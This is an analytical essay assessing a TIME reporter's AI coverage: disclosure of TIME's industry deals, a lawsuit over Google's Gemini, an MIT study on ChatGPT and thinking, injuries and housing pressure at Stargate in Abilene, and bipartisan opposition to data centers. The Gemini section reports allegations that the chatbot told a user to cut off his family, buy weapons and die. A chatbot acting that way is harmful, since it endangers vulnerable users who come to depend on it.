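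The article is more critical of its subjects than the cover is, but access to them still weakens the reporting. A reporter who gets an interview with a busy executive naturally wants to use what he said, and a forecast makes a lively quotation whether or not it is sound. Huang's prediction of fivefold growth in world output and Son's prediction about machine intelligence would both be astonishing if they came true. The writers balance the general optimism with warnings about a bubble, but they don't ask either man how he arrived at his number. They also quote Huang's view that AI has increased demand for radiologists without checking whether AI was the cause.

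A magazine that looks for influential people also flatters them in a subtler way, because it tends to explain events by what a few people did. Even a harsh portrait can exaggerate how much one executive controls. The article says that humanity is speeding toward an automated future "thanks to Huang, Son, Altman, and other AI titans." Yet it also credits unnamed OpenAI researchers with the method that made chatbots better at reasoning, and describes how two governments pushed companies to go faster.

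TIME answered in its August 2026 staff memo that it covers AI "through access and accountability" and with careful scrutiny. The editors wrote this just after praising a cover story that drew on "unprecedented access" to OpenAI. Chow's record supports the reply fairly well, because he has covered subjects that a reporter anxious to stay on good terms with the companies involved would probably have avoided. In the first half of 2026 he reported on the lawsuit over Google's chatbot, on Oracle workers who had helped develop the AI that they said displaced them, and on Stargate, in which Oracle and OpenAI are partners.

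### TIME's own interests

TIME earns money from the industry it covers. OpenAI and TIME announced a multiyear deal in June 2024 but did not publish a price. The deal lets OpenAI use TIME's current articles and archive, and ChatGPT cites and links to TIME when it uses them. In return, TIME can build products with OpenAI's technology. The Person of the Year article discloses this agreement and a content licensing deal with Amazon.

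It also discloses that Salesforce, Benioff's software company, is an investor in Anthropic. The New York Post had described Salesforce as a major investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that Salesforce had created a $500 million fund for AI companies. A TIME spokesperson told the newspaper that the 2024 list included disclosures for every company it mentioned that Salesforce's investment arm backed.

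Salesforce is also an AI business, and its executives have been on the list. TIME chose Clara Shih, then head of Salesforce AI, in 2023; Silvio Savarese, the company's chief scientist, in 2024; and Adam Evans, who had taken over Salesforce AI, in 2025. Salesforce is large enough that these choices may be fair, but an outsider can't tell whether the editors would have made all three if someone else owned the magazine. Chow didn't write any of the three profiles.

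The lists also support a growing events business. TIME held AI events in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco in 2026, and plans to hold its first TIME100 AI Leadership Forum in Washington in 2027. The people it wants as speakers are often people its reporters cover, which gives TIME a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if no one ever mentions this to a reporter.

TIME also put an AI chatbot on its website. In December 2025 the linguist Emily Bender criticized the chatbot, which readers could not close. In Tech Policy Lab's *Time's new AI agent undermines journalism, Faculty Associate says* (2025), she objected to offering journalists' work as "papier-mâché." Jacobs hoped the chatbot would lead people to spend more time with TIME's journalism.

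### The charge that TIME was too alarmist

In September 2026 TIME faced the opposite complaint. In *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) accused the magazine of hiding funding ties behind an alarmist cover story. Townhall listed Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, major donor to AI safety work and early investor in Anthropic, among the article's keywords. A day later, Crozier (2026) made a related charge about organizations that warn of harm from AI in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

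TIME disclosed at least one outside funding tie, stating on Tharin Pillay's author page that the Tarbell Fellowship, which pays journalists to cover AI, supported Pillay's work at the magazine. But readers could easily miss a notice on one reporter's page, so it only partly answers a complaint about what TIME told readers of a cover story. TIME appears not to have replied publicly. Even if the complaint is justified, it doesn't show that the story's warnings are wrong.

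Perrigo wrote the cover story, and Townhall's charge doesn't concern Chow's reporting or connect him with the fellowship. The charge would matter for Chow's work only if donors influenced coverage across the magazine, and neither the charge nor the existence of a fellowship establishes that.

The two complaints against TIME, that it flatters AI companies and that it frightens people about them, seem to conflict. But either kind of suspected influence should produce friendly coverage of Anthropic, since Benioff's company has a stake in it and the conservative critics suspect its allies of paying for the alarming coverage. Chow hasn't been especially friendly to Anthropic. He wondered on the radio whether its concern for safety was partly messaging, and the Person of the Year article calls it the lab that "styles itself as the most safety-conscious."

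## Harm to users, workers and towns, and the opposition to AI

The gravest danger in the 2023 cover story was an AI that people could no longer control. Chow's later reporting is mostly about harm that has already happened to particular people. A grieving father or an injured truck driver can describe what happened to him, and documents can often confirm it, which makes the evidence more direct than any evidence about extinction can be. But a reporter must also show that AI, or the hurry to build it, caused the harm, and Chow's cases vary a good deal in how well they show this.

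### A lawsuit over Gemini

On March 4, 2026, Chow reported on a lawsuit by Joel Gavalas that blames Google's chatbot Gemini for the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025. The family alleges that Jonathan came to believe Gemini was his wife. According to TIME's summary, the filings allege that Gemini told him to cut off his family and buy weapons. The family also alleges that the chatbot sent him, armed, to a site near Miami's airport and later encouraged him to die.

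Google responded that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company admitted its models are not perfect. Both accounts may be true, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline and then return to the fantasy. The chat logs can show what Gemini wrote, but a complaint quotes only the parts that help the plaintiff. It is much harder to establish whether Gavalas would have lived without the chatbot.

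### The MIT study of ChatGPT and thinking

In June 2025 Chow reported on an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, under the headline "ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills, According to a New MIT Study." The researchers divided 54 people aged 18 to 39 from the Boston area into three groups and had them write short essays on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google's search engine, and the third had no help. Each person wrote three essays over several months, and electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity as they wrote.

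The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Most of its members couldn't quote correctly from an essay they had just written. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who went from writing unaided to using ChatGPT showed strong brain activity, so the tool may do less harm to people who have already done the work themselves.

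The headline goes further than these results, even with "may" in it. To show that ChatGPT erodes critical thinking, researchers would have to test people's critical thinking before and after they used it. Kosmyna's team measured brain activity during one kind of task, and anyone who hands over part of a task will probably put less effort into it. The fourth session came closer to testing a lasting effect, but it had very few participants. Chow did tell readers that the sample was small and that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. He also reported that Kosmyna published early because she feared policymakers would soon put chatbots in kindergartens.

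### Injuries at Stargate

Chow's best-documented case is the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) cites files from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) on three accidents in 2025 that broke workers' legs. In May, an excavator pinned a man and also fractured his pelvis. A week later, glass panels weighing 1,400 pounds fell on another worker. In July, a jack slipped and knocked a third worker off a ladder.

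The glass accident has the clearest link to the AI race, because the subcontractor told OSHA that its "employees were in a rush to complete the project." Chow wrote that the companies behind Stargate wanted to move fast to beat China in "the AI arms race," so by 2026 he was also using that phrase for rivalry between countries. After the excavator accident, OSHA fined DPR Construction, a lead contractor, $5,674 for not training workers to avoid the danger. DPR blamed the employee, and OSHA withdrew the fine in a settlement. Debbie Berkowitz, a former OSHA adviser, told Chow that withdrawing the fine was "highly unusual" when a company had agreed to fix a hazard.

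Other claims rest on less evidence. Two delivery drivers are suing contractors over injuries, and DPR, the defendant in one case, denies all the allegations. Two electricians, who spoke anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, said managers called cold drinking water a "luxury" and took away fans in the Texas summer. One worker said an ambulance came every day for a week. The county sheriff's log shows only 14 emergency calls from the first site since December 2024, so that week would account for a large share of them unless ambulances also came without a 911 call. The log may well be incomplete, since it omits the accident behind one of the lawsuits.

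Oracle, OpenAI's partner in Stargate, replied the same day in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026). Souders wrote that the site's injury rate was about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark and that nobody had died from the work. He added that Oracle had received no reports of managers discouraging workers from drinking water. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because workers who fear for their jobs may not complain. Oracle also declined to give Chow the data behind its injury rate.

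The injury rate Oracle claimed could still be right. The US government measures injuries per 200,000 hours, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year, and the construction rate is roughly two. At that rate, the 20 million hours worked at Abilene would produce about 200 recorded injuries, while Oracle's claim implies about 80. The handful that Chow documented is consistent with either total. He cited a study that estimated employers' logs miss between 33% and 69% of injuries and illnesses, but undercounting also lowers the industry rate, so it would make Abilene look safer by comparison only if contractors there missed a larger share than others did. Chow acknowledged that comparison with the industry was difficult. He established that several people suffered serious injuries, at least one of them during rushed work, but not that Stargate is more dangerous than other building sites.

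### Housing in Abilene and Henrico County

Stargate's workers need housing, and in February 2026 Chow reported that the construction boom had caused a housing crisis in Abilene. One person told him, "Nobody can find a place to live." Residents have made the same complaint on a website run by the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich. The site has more than 12,000 reports from around the country. Of those, 40 concern data centers in and near Abilene, most commonly their effect on housing. Some residents described rents rising as much as fourfold. Because the reports come from people who chose to complain, they don't show what a typical tenant pays.

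The shortage could arise because many of the workers are temporary. Several thousand people were building the complex, but Fortune (2025) reported that only about 1,700 would work there permanently. Housing developers have little reason to build lasting homes for workers who will soon leave, and landlords can charge more in the meantime. Other effects will outlast construction. Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran, told The Texas Tribune that she learned of OpenAI's plans only well after work began beside her ranch. The site's gas-fired power plant now stands about 500 yards from her house. Crusoe, the site's developer, responded that the project had "contributed meaningfully to the economic development" of Abilene.

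Henrico County, next to Richmond, Virginia, has done better. In March 2026 Chow described how its leaders spend data center revenue on housing through a fund they started in 2024 with $60 million. The comparison is a little unfair to Abilene, because Henrico already had data centers to tax and belongs to a large metropolitan area that can absorb construction workers more easily. Abilene had to house thousands of newcomers before much revenue arrived, and it had agreed to give up most of the project's property tax. A fund like Henrico's could help Abilene later but would have come too late for the first tenants.

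The money has not ended opposition around Richmond either. In August 2026 a Henrico civic group co-hosted a town hall there about data centers, and close to 300 people attended, according to RVA Magazine's *I Went to the Data Center Town Hall at Studio Two Three* (2026).

### "The People vs. AI"

Chow's February 2026 cover story also begins in Richmond. The print edition credits Harry Booth as co-author. Chow and Booth describe nearly 200 Republicans and Democrats who drove in from farms and Washington's outer suburbs and gathered in a church on an icy morning. When state senator Danica Roem asked whether they were tired of both parties ignoring them, they gave her a standing ovation. They marched to the state capitol and spent the day telling lawmakers about their fears over electricity, water and noise.

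The story then widens to AI in general. Its subjects include Trump loyalists, democratic socialists, and nurses and filmmakers who worry about what their work loses when it involves AI. According to TIME's note on the cover, Chow also interviewed the parents of a child who died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot, and Michael Grayston, a pastor in Austin who fears that the technology is disconnecting families. Chow and Booth argue that these people agree at least that "AI is moving too fast."

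They support this with a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. Another 38% were equally concerned and excited. Chow and Booth also acknowledge that most Americans use AI tools, so many people evidently use the technology despite distrusting where it is going.

### Elections and polls on data centers

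According to TIME's note, fears about data centers had already begun to shape elections in Georgia and Virginia. In November 2025, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, unseated Republicans on the Georgia commission that sets electricity rates, Fortune (2025) reported. In Virginia, John McAuliff won his Republican-leaning district by less than two percentage points and partly credits his focus on data centers and utility costs, according to Quartz.

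Almost any issue could have decided a race as close as McAuliff's. Georgia's voters had another reason to be angry, because the commission had approved several rate increases since 2023 (TIME's *Alicia Johnson*, 2026). Chow's June 2026 report on activists in elections gives a clearer example. Residents of Festus, Missouri, voted out half the city council after its members approved a $6 billion data center.

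That report also covered new data center bans in Seattle and two smaller cities, and a three-year halt to data center tax breaks in Arizona. But activists lost in El Paso, where the council voted 5–3 to keep Meta's tax breaks after about 180 people spoke against them for more than eight hours.

Politicians in both parties have since taken up the issue. Abdul El-Sayed rallied in front of an OpenAI and Oracle construction site in Michigan and then narrowly won the Democratic primary for the US Senate, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). In August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that AI companies had "basically dug their own grave," as Tangermann reported in *Texas Governor Suddenly Turns on Data Centers as Backlash Grows* (2026).

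In a Gallup poll from May 2026, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data center in their area. Surveys differ on how Republicans compare with Democrats. *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (Garimella, 2026) puts opposition at roughly 70% in both parties. Spotlight PA (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans and 44% of moderate ones opposed a local data center, so the conservatives were closer to Democrats than the moderates were. On either set of figures, Chow and Booth were right that opposition to data centers is bipartisan. But a question about building nearby doesn't measure opposition to AI, since someone who likes ChatGPT may not want a power plant next door.

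### Whether the opponents want the same things

A victory for one group of opponents would often do little to satisfy the others, which is a reason to doubt that they form a single movement. Johnson wants data centers to bear their own costs. If they did, many of her voters might be content, and AI could advance about as fast as before. Stronger safeguards for teenagers would answer some bereaved parents' demands but do nothing for Garcia. The electricians in Abilene complained about how managers treated them, and a ban on data centers would take away their work altogether.

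People who fear AI could cause human extinction want limits on the most powerful models, wherever companies train them. A local ban may only move a data center to the next county, but enough bans could slow the whole industry. Spotlight PA reports that opponents stalled or blocked at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

The conservative writer Rod Dreher quotes someone who interviewed opponents of data centers and was surprised at how seldom they mentioned the technology unless asked. The interviewer said that people in the tech world worry that a "big model" is scary, but the opponents were afraid of big corporations. Bapna, in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet*, likewise separates frustration with how companies build data centers from distrust of what the buildings are for. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over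 AI power* (2026) connects the two more closely, describing the land disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life.

The opponents in these accounts look more like a coalition than a single movement. They distrust the same companies for different reasons, and they can help one another. Garimella points out that towns control the land and permits that technology companies need, which gives ordinary people unusual leverage. Bereaved parents and worried researchers lack that leverage. In *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a writer who believes superintelligence is near urges AI reformers to join forces with grassroots activists despite "ideological discomfort." The appeal implies that the two groups are not yet united.

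### The MAGA letter and the pope's encyclical

In May 2026, more than 60 of President Trump's supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, asked him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). More than 30 pastors signed the request, as Maginnis noted in *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026).

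In a passage reprinted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026), Chow wrote that the White House's pro-technology faction was "in danger of being overtaken by an AI safety movement within MAGA." He had some grounds for this, since David Sacks had announced in March that he was leaving his White House role, and senior officials were reportedly pressing for guardrails.

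Within days, however, Trump postponed an executive order on AI that included a plan for voluntary testing, which was less than the compulsory testing the signers had asked for. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks had warned him that voluntary tests would become a licensing system in practice. Trump's dismissal of the labs' warnings that September makes Chow's forecast look premature.

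Conservatives also disagree about how much regulation they want. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, fought a 2025 attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, she said she wanted Texas to keep its "light touch" but protect children, a much weaker policy than requiring government approval of every powerful model.

A week after the letter, Chow reported on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on protecting human beings in the age of AI. He contrasted the pope's call to "disarm" AI with Trump's policies on autonomous weapons and regulation, though the encyclical never mentions Trump. Bannon had publicly criticized Leo's election the year before, but both men now wanted governments to restrain AI. This is good evidence for Chow's idea that AI brings together people who agree on little else, though the two might not support the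 same law.

### The case for building

Apart from the race with China, the industry's case for building is mostly about money. In OPB's *Virginia is for … data centers?* (2025), Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, cited $24 billion of investment in Virginia in a single year. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who co-chairs another industry group, told Chow that Arizona's halt on tax breaks would send jobs and tax revenue to neighboring states. She also blamed a "foreign influence campaign" for the opposition.

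Garimella rejects that explanation but thinks the facts mostly favor the industry. He writes that through 2024 data centers didn't raise electricity bills and in some places lowered them. This can happen when a large new customer shares the fixed costs of the grid. But if a utility has to build new plants and power lines for that customer, it may pass part of the cost to other customers. The United States has about 4,000 data centers and nearly 3,000 more on the way, according to TIME's note, so the record through 2024 is a poor guide to future bills. The industry's argument about jobs is weaker, since Meta expects its $10 billion data center in Louisiana to employ only 300 to 500 people permanently, according to Fortune.

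In January 2026 OpenAI promised to cover its own energy costs so that its Stargate sites wouldn't raise local electricity prices. It also promised to limit its water use and draw up a plan with each community. If OpenAI keeps these promises, it will address one of the main complaints in Georgia and Virginia. But lower bills wouldn't help a tenant in Abilene whose rent has doubled, or a worker employed by a subcontractor several steps removed from OpenAI.

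Gallup found 71% opposition to data centers four months after OpenAI made its promises. Garimella thinks larger payments can backfire because residents take them as a sign that something is wrong. He thinks people will accept data centers once they can see what AI does for them, but the companies need to build the data centers before they can show this.
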